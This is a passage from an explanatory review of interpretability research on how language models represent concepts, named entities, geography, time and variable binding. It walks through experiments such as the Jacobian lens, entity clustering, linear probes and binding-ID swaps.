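Both sides give the same activation, and each entry is active on the same inputs as before, but the direction for *dog* contains less of *animal* on the right. The theory can therefore specify when *dog* is active without specifying how much of *animal* its direction includes. It also doesn't give a value for *M*, so the number of a model's concepts remains unknown even if the theory is correct.

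### A list taken from the vocabulary

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, avoids choosing a dictionary size by starting from words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) compute one direction at each layer for every token in the model's vocabulary, so each direction is already labeled with its token. The direction for "spider" is the one that, on average, makes the model more likely to say "spider", now or later in the text.

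To find it, the researchers ask what a small change to an activation h_ℓ at layer ℓ and position *t* would do to the activations in the final layer, at that position and all later ones. For small changes the effect is nearly linear, and a table of rates of change, called a Jacobian matrix, describes it. They average this matrix over positions and over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

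The model computes token scores by multiplying its final activation by a matrix W_U, which has one row for each token. The rows of W_U J_ℓ are the directions for layer ℓ.

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, and its later layers on average swap them. If the row of W_U for "dog" is (1, 0), then the "dog" direction at the earlier layer is (0, 1), because a change to the second number there becomes a change to the first number at the end. The logit lens, an older method, applies W_U directly to the earlier layer, so it would wrongly use (1, 0). Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to any one prompt and leaves the activation's general tendency to make the model produce a particular word.

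Gurnee and colleagues worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its middle layers, the highest-scoring words often appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", one of these words was "spider".

### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers exchanged them. Take the directions for "spider" and "ant" as the columns of a matrix *V*. The two numbers in *c* = V†h, where V† is the pseudoinverse of *V*, say how much of each direction the activation contains. If *c′* is the same pair in reverse order, the new activation is

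h′ = h + V(c′ − c).

The swap leaves everything at right angles to the two directions unchanged. It changed the model's answer from 8 legs to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step of this kind, the swap produced the answer that matched the new concept in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, to test whether the "spider" direction simply contains some of the "8" direction. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17 per cent, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the number.

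A stricter test is whether the same swap works for many questions. Exchanging "France" for "China" correctly changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Failures were more common when the original concept's direction was weak before the swap, so the model may represent the concept in some other way in those cases.

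Each direction is tied to a word, but the swaps suggest that it represents what the word refers to and not just the word itself. When the researchers asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" were active. Replacing them with the directions for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese character for "big" to the one for "long", which would be unlikely if the directions stood only for English spellings.

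The lens covers only part of what the model represents. The component of an activation that it can describe never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish while researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author in that language. Yet it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the text, and still noticed when the passage switched language partway through. The model must therefore carry the information that guides its choice of words in some other form, which the swap did not change.

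In other cases the word does not appear at all. When asked to continue a passage that called for an adjective, the model supplied one, but "adjective" was absent from the readout. The word did appear when the model was asked which part of speech would come next. A researcher who used the lens to list the model's concepts would find *adjective* under only one of the two instructions, although the model's choice of word depended on the distinction in both.

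### One idea, many words

The vocabulary fixes how many directions there are, but the number of active ones is not a count of concepts. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 directions were active above chance. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache suspect that reading the contents out as tokens inflates this figure, because several words may describe facets of a single object or scene. The true content may be closer to one overall state or context than to dozens of separate items.

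An experiment with lists of words supports them. After Sonnet 4.5 had read only "shark", the readout already included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". As it read a list of 80 words from one category, nearly all of them soon appeared in the readout, including those it had not yet reached. When the words were unrelated, the readout held only about six of those already read at any time across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. When a list of animals switched to colours, the animals disappeared from the readout within a few words. The many animal words therefore seem to describe one category by its members rather than many remembered animals.

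Dehaene and Naccache also think the lens helps to answer critics who say language models parrot words without grasping concepts, because it reveals structured representations behind the words. The swaps show that the model can use a concept in several ways. But Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the structure is largely missing from the readout. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, the list does not show that the spider has eight legs. Chalmers's two sentences, "kill humans" and "don't kill humans", could both produce lists with the same two words at the top.

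Concepts whose names take several tokens pose a different problem. *Prompt injection*, a trick in which someone hides instructions in text that a model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and a person has to recognise that the two belong together. Gurnee and colleagues propose ways of computing directions for whole phrases, but they think these still need improvement. The problem is worst for individual people and places, since many of their names are longer than one token. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary had a single entry for the Golden Gate Bridge, but when the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about the bridge while it copied a sentence, the lens detected the word "bridge", which could refer to any bridge.

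## Named people and places: when different names share one representation

If a language model distinguishes individuals as people do, its activations for all mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge should share something that its activations for other bridges lack. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues tested this in *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) for nearly 8,000 entities, their term for named people, places, organisations and other things.

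A name can refer to several entities. "Georgia" is a country and an American state, and "Oxford" can be a city, a university, a town in Mississippi or a parliamentary constituency. An entity can also have several names, as with "Māori All Blacks" and "NZ Maori", which are the same rugby team. A model with one representation for each name would have a single representation for both Georgias and two for the rugby team.

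Sakata and colleagues measure how ambiguous a name is by the entropy of its uses:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the name's occurrences that refer to entity *i*. In their data "Ohio" means the state 198 times and the river 12 times, which gives an entropy of 0.22 with natural logarithms. "Oxford" has four meanings, with 26, 13, 6 and 6 occurrences, and an entropy of 1.20. To measure how much an entity's names vary, they count the single-character edits needed to turn one name into another, divide by the length of the longer name, and average over all pairs of the entity's names. "Emmy" and "Emmys" differ by one edit in five characters, or 0.2.

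### Purity and inverse purity

To score a model, the researchers average the activation vectors of each entity's mentions in the dataset, then assign every mention to the nearest average. The mentions assigned to an entity's average form its cluster, which may include mentions of other entities.

The purity of a cluster is the share of its mentions that belong to its most common entity, so it falls when the cluster mixes different people. The inverse purity of an entity is the share of its mentions that end up in its own cluster, so it falls when one person's mentions end up in other people's clusters.

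Suppose each activation is a single number. Three mentions of Barack Obama are at 0, 1 and 8, and two mentions of Michelle Obama are at 9 and 11. The average is 3 for Barack and 10 for Michelle. The mention of Barack at 8 is closer to 10 than to 3, so it joins Michelle's cluster.

| Person | Mentions in the cluster | Purity | Inverse purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | 0, 1 | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| Michelle Obama | 8, 9, 11 | 2/3 | 2/2 |

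Weighting purity by the size of each cluster gives (2 + 2)/5 = 0.8. Weighting inverse purity by each person's number of mentions also gives (2 + 2)/5 = 0.8. The two totals differ only if another entity's mentions outnumber an entity's own in its cluster. Sakata and colleagues combine them into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity)

Here it is also 0.8, and a perfect separation would score 1.

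### Five models and 160,000 sentences

The researchers tested GPT-2, Llama-2 7B and 13B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B on sentences from ZELDA, a dataset that labels each mention of an entity with its Wikipedia article. They kept 7,877 entities with at least five mentions each, in 164,516 sentences. These models read from left to right, so the researchers gave them each sentence twice in a row ("Alice went to Paris. Alice went to Paris"). They used the vector for the last token of the name in the second copy, because by then the model has read the whole sentence. They then reduced every vector to 20 numbers.

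The table gives F1 scores averaged over easy and hard names (strictly, the area under a curve of F1 against difficulty). FastText is an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, whatever the context. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because Sakata and colleagues grouped mentions by name for the first and by entity for the second.

| Representation | Ambiguous names | Varied names |
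|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, layer 0 | 0.381 | 0.290 |
| Llama-2 7B, layer 1 | 0.808 | 0.473 |
| Llama-2 7B, layer 8 | 0.868 | 0.817 |
| Llama-2 7B, layer 32 | 0.877 | 0.635 |
| GPT-2, best layer | 0.801 | 0.663 |
| FastText | 0.352 | 0.611 |
| One random vector for each name | 0.375 | 0.413 |
| A new random vector for each mention | 0.666 | 0.003 |

At their best layers, the five models scored between 0.80 and 0.89 on ambiguous names and between 0.66 and 0.84 on varied ones. In Llama-2 7B, every "Georgia" has the same vector at layer 0, but the two Georgias are clearly separate at layer 8. Most of the improvement on ambiguous names comes in the first layer, as soon as attention can bring in other words from the sentence. Bringing different names for one entity together takes several layers, and much of that gain is lost by the last layer. Sakata and colleagues suggest that predicting the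 next word interferes there.

All the models did worse on entities with a name variability above 0.8. For example, Llama-2 7B scored only 0.5 on the basketball team Saski Baskonia, which also appears as "Taugrés". FastText scored 0.611 on varied names, close to GPT-2's best result, so GPT-2 adds little to what the spelling and general associations of the words already provide, while the larger models clearly add more.

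### Why random vectors can score 0.99

The reduction to 20 numbers deals with a flaw in the measure. Suppose every mention gets a random vector of *d* independent numbers, each with variance 1, and each entity has *n* mentions. A mention is part of its own entity's average and pulls that average towards itself. Its expected squared distance is

to its own average: d(1 − 1/n)

to another entity's average: d(1 + 1/n)

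With five mentions per entity, these are 0.8*d* and 1.2*d*. The gap of 0.4*d* grows in proportion to *d*, while chance variation grows only with the square root of *d*, so with enough dimensions nearly every random vector is closest to its own average. In the study, random vectors of 4,096 numbers scored 0.99, and Llama-2 7B's activations, which are the same size, scored 0.93. With 20 numbers, random vectors scored 0.01, and Llama-2 7B's activations, reduced to that size, scored 0.91.

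The low-dimensional test therefore rules out the explanation that any set of distinct vectors would have done as well. But the control isn't quite fair, because the researchers generated the random vectors with 20 numbers each, while they reduced the model's vectors to that size by linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels. This method looks for directions along which the averages of the labelled groups are far apart compared with the spread inside each group, so it partly creates the separation that the score then measures. The researchers didn't apply it to random vectors of 4,096 numbers, where it might also have found some accidental separation.

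FastText vectors did go through the reduction, and they scored 0.85 across the whole dataset, the same as GPT-2. This shows that vectors that ignore context can score this high when most names are unambiguous. The comparison does not fully settle the matter for the larger models, because a FastText vector has only 300 numbers and is the same wherever the name occurs. That gives the reduction much less to exploit than 4,096 numbers that change with every sentence.

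The layers of Llama-2 7B offer a better comparison. From layer 1 onwards, every vector has 4,096 numbers and varies with its context, so the reduction has similar freedom to fit the labels at each layer. The score for varied names rises from 0.473 at layer 1 to 0.817 at layer 8, which must reflect a change in the activations. Fitting the reduction on some sentences and computing purity on others, or shuffling the labels before fitting, could show how much of the 0.817 comes from the labels. Sakata and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to name the entity and tested it on mentions it had not seen. It scored around 0.9, but its input was the same 20 numbers produced by the reduction.

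For ambiguous names, the most relevant control gives each mention a new random vector. It scored 0.666 even with only 20 numbers per vector, probably because the researchers scored these names one at a time and each name had only two or three entities on average. Sakata and colleagues rightly call this score coincidental, but it means the models' advantage over chance is smaller than the comparison with FastText suggests.

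None of the controls uses the other words in the sentence. A sentence about the country Georgia may mention Tbilisi, and one about the state may mention Atlanta, so an average of the vectors for the surrounding words might separate the two Georgias quite well without representing either. The result for ambiguous names shows that the model combines the name with its context. The result for varied names is better evidence for a representation of the entity, because "Māori All Blacks" and "NZ Maori" must have similar representations across many different sentences.

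### From clusters to answers

Two further experiments tested whether the separation affects what the model does. In one, the researchers took 20 organisations whose names vary little and 20 whose names vary a lot, and had Llama-2 7B complete sentences such as "[X] was founded in" using each name. The model gave its most common answer for an organisation 71 per cent of the time in the first group and 39 per cent in the second. This fits the idea that the model treats very different names as different entities. However, unusual names are probably rarer in the training text, so the model may have learned less about what they refer to. The inconsistent answers were often close, as when Llama-2 dated the "Holy Cross Brothers" to 1847 and the "Brothers of Holy Cross" to 1845.

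In the other experiment, an intervention, Sakata and colleagues copied the activation for a mention from its original sentence into the position of "X" in the question "Does X refer to A or B?" One option was the correct entity and the other was the entity with the most similar activations, such as San Diego and San Francisco. With activations from layer 4, Llama-2 13B chose correctly about 74 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing, so later layers can use information about the entity in the copied activation. But when the mention and the correct option are both "San Diego", the model could succeed by recognising the name. Testing only ambiguous names like "Georgia", or different names for the same entity like "Taugrés" and "Saski Baskonia", would remove that clue. The model also tended to choose correctly more often for entities with higher F1 scores, but the correlation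 was weak (0.18).

### Whose count is it?

The experiment does not show how many entities the model distinguishes. There are 7,877 averages because the researchers computed one for each entity in the dataset. If the model represented Obama the senator and Obama the president separately, averaging would combine the two groups, and the score could still be perfect as long as no other entity was nearby. If the model represented two entities as one, the researchers would notice only if both were in the data. Sakata and colleagues point out that a model that confuses Barack with Michelle Obama will not score lower for it on a dataset without Michelle.

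The labels also reflect choices that people could make differently. Wikipedia has one article on the city of Oxford and another on the constituency, so a model that treats them as one place loses points. Sakata and colleagues doubt that perfect separation is always desirable, since some overlap between painters, musicians and novelists might help a model represent artists in general.

Assigning each mention to the nearest average also guarantees that sameness is transitive, unlike the "same object" signal in image models. This transitivity comes from the scoring method, since the activations are only more or less similar to one another. To count the entities a model represents, a researcher would need to find groups without telling the algorithm how many there are or which mentions go together.

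### Reading a map from place names

A model that keeps two Georgias apart might represent them only as different topics. If the representations also contained the places' locations, that would be stronger evidence that they are about places. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for this in the Llama-2 models in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They gave each model a name, such as "Los Angeles" or "Cleopatra", and stored the activation at the name's last token. Then they trained linear probes on these activations to predict the latitude and longitude of places or the dates of people, works and news headlines.

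Their probe is a ridge regression. If *A* contains the activations and *Y* the correct coordinates or dates, it chooses the weights *W* that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The second term discourages large weights, which limits how well the probe can memorise individual names. The table gives R² on new names at 60 per cent of the model's depth. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

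| Names | Number | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

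Probes with a hidden layer did little better than probes without one. Accuracy rose through the first half of the model's layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for the location before giving the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered accuracy.

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves point out that the probe could be drawing the map. Suppose the model has one direction for "in France", another for "in Norway" and so on, with no information about where the countries are. A probe could predict latitude by adding

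46 × (in France) + 62 × (in Norway) + …

The numbers 46 and 62 are rough latitudes that the probe has learned from the labels. In that case, the model would represent a place's country but not its location.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on data that left out every place in one country, then applied them to that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. For the 70B model, leaving out the country raised this error from 0.071 to 0.164, where random guessing gives 0.5. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents geography itself, and note that it could also have a hierarchy of regions larger than countries.

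Researchers also ran a smaller test of whether the model uses what it represents. One unit in Llama-2 7B correlates at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they held this unit at different values, the model predicted different decades for a famous song, a film and a book after the words "was written in 19". They tried nine other units for comparison, none chosen for any connection with dates. The result shows that the model uses the unit to choose a decade, but three examples with the same wording don't show that the unit serves as a general timeline.

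### What word statistics already contain

The names of nearby places tend to occur with the same languages, currencies, politicians and neighbouring towns. A probe could therefore recover locations from a record of which words occur together. For this reason, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say more work is needed to show that Gurnee and Tegmark's maps are *learned* in the sense they use.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis of places worldwide and historical figures. He used the same lists of names but replaced Llama-2's activations with fixed word vectors, which earlier algorithms had computed from how often words appear near each other. For a name of several words, he averaged their vectors. The vectors predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and years of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Gurnee and Tegmark had dismissed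 earlier results from word vectors because those results covered only a few hundred well-known cities and were fairly weak. Barenholtz tested tens of thousands of names, and his vectors explained about half of the variation.

Llama-2 still does much better than this, partly because it can identify which place or person a name refers to. Barenholtz showed this with Wikipedia2Vec, which learns one fixed vector for every word and another for every Wikipedia article. A place with its own article therefore has its own unambiguous vector. The table covers the names that have an article vector.

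| Representation | Latitude / longitude (R²) | Median error (km) | Year of death (R²) | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The first two rows come from the same text and the same training, so the difference between them shows how much it helps to have the right referent. With the right referent, fixed associations predict year of death about as well as Llama-2 does. Llama-2 still does clearly better on places, especially in the typical error. The article vectors show that a high R² is possible without any computation on the name in context. Barenholtz does not present this as a fair comparison, since the article vectors are given the referent while Llama-2 has to infer it from the name.

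He also found that much of R² depends on sorting names into broad groups. Word associations would supply this kind of sorting. A predictor that gives every place the average position of its true country has an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than Llama-2, and knowing only the century gives a near-perfect score on year of death. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predictions and the true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude.

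But Llama-2 seems to contain more detail than these correlations suggest. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear function could predict from the country, a new probe could no longer locate places on the world map, but its predictions within countries correlated with the true positions at 0.55 and 0.53, well above the original probe's. The original probe had to minimise errors across the whole world, which probably led it to neglect smaller differences. Gurnee and Tegmark's score of 0.799 for places in the United States also suggests this, because those places are all in one country. However, that score could come from information about the state alone, and Barenholtz did not repeat that part of the study. Some of the remaining information within countries is also in the word vectors, since removing the part they predict lowers the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39.

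When he left out a whole continent, every R² for both kinds of representation was below zero, which is worse than guessing the average position. Llama-2 scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When he left out whole periods of history, Llama-2 scored 0.19 for year of death, while all the fixed vectors scored below zero. So Llama-2's timeline may contain a little information that the associations lack.

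### Why text has the shape of a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how co-occurrence can produce such maps. They assume that how often two dates or places appear together depends only on the distance between them, apart from how common each one is:

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(distance between *i* and *j*)

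Here P(i, j) is the probability of finding words *i* and *j* near each other in a text, and *C* falls as the distance grows. So 1850 and 1860 appear together more often than chance by about as much as 1900 and 1910 do. The researchers prove that, under this assumption, the components of word vectors trained on co-occurrence form waves. One component changes slowly along the timeline, and others rise and fall more quickly. The slowest waves form a circle for the months, which repeat, and an open curve for years.

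A linear probe can read the date by adding up these waves, since a sum of sines and cosines can approximate the straight line f(x) = x. The slowest wave gives a rough position from early to late, and each faster wave refines it. The researchers found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of language models. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) likewise fitted curved structures to Llama-2 7B's activations for release dates and places in the United States. If the maps are curved, a linear probe trained on part of one could easily fail on the rest, so the poor results for missing continents don't show that the model has no map there.

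The waves do not depend only on direct pairings of names. When Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from their statistics, the word vectors still formed a circle of months in the right order. The time of year also affects the statistics of many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", and the researchers treat it as a hidden variable behind the text. This makes the choice between "a place" and "a pattern in text" less clear. The pattern exists because people write about places that really are near each other, so a state that follows the pattern carries information about the places. Whether the state also *represents* them depends on how the model uses it.

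In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from similar evidence. They used commercial models that turn a text into a single vector, and defined a time axis by subtracting the vectors of late documents from those of early ones. Projecting American presidents' State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 onto this axis put them in roughly chronological order. They count this as a further sign that such models have grounded representations of the world. But speeches from the same years mention the same people and events, so word associations explain the result equally well.

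Evidence about whether models use these representations of time and place is still limited. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in languages with plenty of training text, models reason better about dates when linear probes can read those dates more accurately from their activations. This would happen if the models used the timeline for their calculations, but a better model might improve at both for other reasons. The swaps that replaced "France" with "China" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answers about capitals and languages, so the model does use information about countries, but the swaps did not test whether it uses a country's position on a map. An experimenter could test the use of position by moving a city's activation north along the latitude direction, then asking the model about the city's climate, its distance from other cities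 and the length of its days in June. If the model uses the city's position, all the answers should change consistently.

Barenholtz recommends tests in which a place's location conflicts with the words around it. An invented town would work well because its name doesn't appear in the training text. Suppose a prompt says that the town of Velm is directly opposite Madrid on the globe. The nearby words are associated with Spain, but the correct position is in New Zealand. If a probe trained on ordinary place names put Velm in New Zealand, word associations would poorly explain the result.

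## People, boxes and their attributes: how a language model keeps individuals apart

A model's information about an invented town has to come from the prompt, because its weights contain nothing about the place. The same is true of most events in a story. Suppose Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name Bob's city. It could have clear directions for Alice, Bob, France and Thailand and still fail, because the same four directions would be active if Alice and Bob swapped countries. The model also has to represent which person goes with which country, which researchers call binding. The image models that link patches of the same object face a similar problem.

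### A shared tag

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models solve the problem with tags, which they call binding IDs. In the example, this would work as follows:

1. The model gives the first person and country tag 0, and the second person and country tag 1. The tags are the same whatever the names and countries are.
2. The activation at "Alice" contains Alice and tag 0. The activation at "Bob" contains Bob and tag 1.
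3. The activation at "France" contains France and tag 0. The activation at "Thailand" contains Thailand and tag 1.
4. When the question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country with Bob's tag, finds Thailand and answers "Bangkok".

If this is right, nothing at "Thailand" refers to Bob. The model could instead store Bob's name there, which would be more direct. To find out which method LLaMA 30B uses, the researchers ran it on two texts with different people and countries. They then replaced the activations at one country, in every layer, with those at the corresponding country in the other text. If a country's activations contained its resident's name, the replacements would contain the name of somebody who wasn't in the first text, and the model couldn't answer. If they contained tags, the model could still answer, because both texts use the same tags.

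When asked about the person in that pair, the model gave the capital of the new country, and its answer about the other person stayed the same. When the researchers replaced both the name and the country, the model answered correctly about the new person. When asked about the person who had been replaced, it gave all the answers roughly equal probability.

Models sometimes bind directly instead of using tags. Feng and Steinhardt found this in Tulu-13B, a model trained to follow instructions, when a prompt listed two options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" before a film review. They took a prompt with the two letters exchanged and copied its activations only at the end of each option, where both prompts had the same words. This changed almost all the answers. If the model had used tags, the copying would have changed nothing, because each option and its place in the list were the same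 in both prompts. The activation at the end of each option must therefore have contained the letter itself.

### Adding and subtracting tags

The researchers next asked what form the tags take. The simplest possibility is that the model adds a vector for the tag to a vector for the country:

h = f(a) + b(k)

Here *a* is the country, *k* is the number of the tag, and *h* is the resulting activation. Names have their own versions of *f* and *b*.

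Suppose f(France) = (4, 1), f(Thailand) = (1, 5), b(0) = (1, 0) and b(1) = (2, 2). The activation at "France" is then (5, 1) and the one at "Thailand" is (3, 7). The difference between the tags is

Δ = b(1) − b(0) = (1, 2).

Adding Δ to the first activation gives (6, 3), which is France with tag 1. Subtracting it from the second gives (2, 5), which is Thailand with tag 0. Alice still has tag 0, so the model should now answer that she lives in Bangkok.

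In a real model nobody can observe *f* and *b* separately, but Δ is easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt took the average activation at the second country over 500 samples and subtracted the average at the first. Both positions had the same mix of countries, so the countries cancelled out and left the difference between the tags. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the original text, corrected for the model's general preference for countries that come later.

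| Question about | No change | Countries' tags swapped | Names' tags swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 99 | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| Second person | 100 | 3 | 1 | 99 |

Swapping one set of tags reversed nearly all the answers, and swapping both sets restored them. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Swapping tags is close to the clean intervention that Harding describes, because it changes where the model places each person without changing its information about each name and country.

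The same tags work for different topics. In a version with three people, the researchers removed the tags, which reduced accuracy to chance (33 per cent), and then added tags estimated from other tasks. Tags from texts about who eats which fruit brought accuracy back to 80 per cent, and tags from coloured shapes brought it to 71 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for tags from the original task. The tags also worked when the names came first and the countries followed in a list, so they don't depend on a name and its country sharing a clause. These results suggest that a tag matches a person to an attribute without containing information about the attribute itself.

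Unlike ticket numbers, the tags lie on a continuous scale. Mixtures of two tags also worked as tags, but the model confused two people when their tags were too close together.

### First in the list or first on the page

In these texts, Alice is the first person listed and her name appears near the start, so tag 0 could stand for Alice herself, her place in the list, or the position of her name in the text.

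Feng and Steinhardt tested whether the model uses position in the text to match people with countries. LLaMA recomputes positions in each layer's attention, so they could change an activation's apparent position without changing the activation itself. Swapping the apparent positions of the two names barely changed the answers. Swapping those of the countries had a small effect, favouring whichever country came later. So the model does not match people with countries by position when it answers, though it could still have based the tag on position when it first processed the name.

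Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the tag mainly records order of appearance. They used texts that list seven boxes with one object in each, for example coffee in Box Z, then a stone in Box M, then a map in Box H. They computed the directions along which activations at the box's letter in the question differ most between boxes. In the middle layers of Llama-2 7B, one of these directions tracked each box's place in the list. When they moved the activation for Box Z one step along it, the model answered that the box contained the stone, and after two steps it answered the map. The steps were not exact, since a third step gave the map again instead of the coat, the fourth object.

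They also separated a box's place in the list from its position in the text. Putting a phrase such as "I will find out that" before the list moves every box later in the text without changing the order. A box's value on this direction correlated strongly with its place in the list and hardly at all with the length of the added phrase. In another test, they repeated one statement about a box before introducing the next, so they could compare boxes at the same text position but at different places in the order of distinct boxes. The activations still lined up by that order. A word-for-word repetition therefore doesn't seem to take up a new place in the list, although the evidence is a plot of activations rather than a change in the model's answers.

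Another result does not fit the name "binding ID" well. Dai and colleagues wrote texts in which the objects and boxes appeared in the same order but were unrelated, for instance with an apple in one place and Box E somewhere else. The order of the objects and the order of the boxes along this direction were still almost as strongly correlated as before. The direction shows the order in which things appear, whether or not the text connects them.

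### Looking something up

The model can use a number only if it can find what goes with it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how Llama-3-70B-Instruct does this in short stories. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and the model has to say what Carla believes is in hers.

According to Prakash and colleagues, the model makes two copies of the order information. One copy, the address, is at the word "coffee", next to information the model may need later. The other, the pointer, is at the end of the question. Attention compares pointers with addresses by a dot product and brings forward the information stored next to the matching address. They call this a lookback, and here it happens twice. The model first uses "second character" and "second container" to look up "second drink". It then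 uses "second drink" to look up "coffee".

To test this, they wrote another story in which Carla comes first and her drink is tea. They copied the activation at the last token of that story's prompt into the original prompt. If the copied activation contained the answer, the model should output "tea". If it contained only a pointer to the first drink, the model should look up the first drink in the original story and output "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

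Copying from layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", while copying from layers after 56 produced "tea". So the model represents the answer as a place in the list for much of the computation and retrieves the drink itself only near the end. The researchers tested 80 stories, all of which the model had already answered correctly, so the result does not show what happens when it makes a mistake.

The method also keeps one character's knowledge apart from another's. If Carla cannot see what Bob is doing, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what she believes is in his container. When a sentence adds that she can observe him, the model forms another tag for who sees whom and uses it to look up what Bob did.

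### Place, name or answer

With two characters, looking things up by place works well. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists and considered two other methods. A model might look for the name in the question, which they call the lexical mechanism. Or it might already have a pointer to the particular word that answers the question, which they call the reflexive mechanism. They designed pairs of texts for which each method predicts a different answer:

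| Place | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |

The question is what Tim loves in the original text and what Ann loves in the second. The researchers copied the activation at the last token from the second text into the original. The answer then reveals what the activation contained:

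- "Jam" means that it contained a place, because Ann is second in the second text and the second item in the original is jam.
- "Ale" means that it contained the name, because Ann loves ale in the original.
- "Pie" means that it pointed to the answer, which was pie in the second text.
- "Tea" means that the copied activation made no difference.

The model would also output "pie" if it had already selected that word. But a pointer works only if the word it points to is present, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that the mechanism fails when the word is absent from the text that receives the activation.

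All three methods appeared in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, Gemma 2 2B relied on place for the first and last groups. In the middle of the list, place accounted for only about 20 per cent of its answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. Name and pointer mattered more there. A causal model that combined all three methods reached 95 per cent agreement with the language models' predictions. The trouble in the middle fits what Feng and Steinhardt saw when tags were close together, since a scale with 20 places probably leaves little room between neighbours.

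The reflexive method makes sense because these models process text from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the model reaches "Tim" before "tea", so the activation at "Tim" cannot include information about tea. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore has to start at "tea", where a pointer to Tim can be stored, and follow the pointer back, rather than search the names for the one that has tea stored with it.

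*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes looking up the name as perhaps the most intuitive, "correct" mechanism. It is correct as long as nobody else in the text has the same name, a condition that matters once things start to change.

### What makes tags appear in training

Feng and Steinhardt found their tags in every sufficiently large model they studied from two families, which raises the question of what produces them. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", for which the correct next word is "tall". The actual words were arbitrary and their pairings changed with each sequence, so no network could learn the answer from the words alone.

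The flip rate is the share of sequences in which exchanging the tags makes the network give the other attribute. It was 23 per cent with a vocabulary of five words and at or near 100 per cent with larger vocabularies. It was also 100 per cent when any word could be an entity or an attribute, but fell to 44 per cent when each word had only one of these roles throughout training. More varied data leaves fewer shortcuts based on particular words, so a general method improves the network's predictions more.

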